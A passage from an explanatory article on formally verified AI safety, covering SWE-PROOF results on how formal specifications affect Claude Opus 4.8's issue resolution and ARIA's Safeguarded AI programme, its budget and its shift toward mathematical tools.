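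SWE-PROOF offers some evidence for both sides, although it concerns software, where the world model is relatively easy to write. When Claude Opus 4.8 received a correct formal specification, the share of issues it resolved rose from 85.0% to about 95%. When it had to write its own, it did no better than without one. In a separate test, only 56% of its specifications passed an audit by other language models, and the others failed mostly because they left out part of the required behaviour. These results fit Dickson's view of where the difficulty lies well, but the ten-point gain shows that a good specification helps once somebody has written it.

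The argument for guarantees is therefore strongest where people can reuse a model and improve it over time. For example, many experts can examine a model of an electricity grid for years, and each error they correct improves every later proof. The argument is much weaker for a question that someone asks once and that only a language model has translated.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is testing the idea in practice. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple set up, began in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. The original plan was for AI systems to help experts write world models and specifications for fields such as electricity grids, and then to produce solutions with proofs. In late 2025 ARIA dropped a planned £18 million award for specialised machine-learning research and put more emphasis on the mathematical tools, because general-purpose models were quickly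 getting better at formal work. Those tools could make world models easier to write and to check for contradictions, but experts in the field and experiments are still needed to check whether a model leaves out something important.
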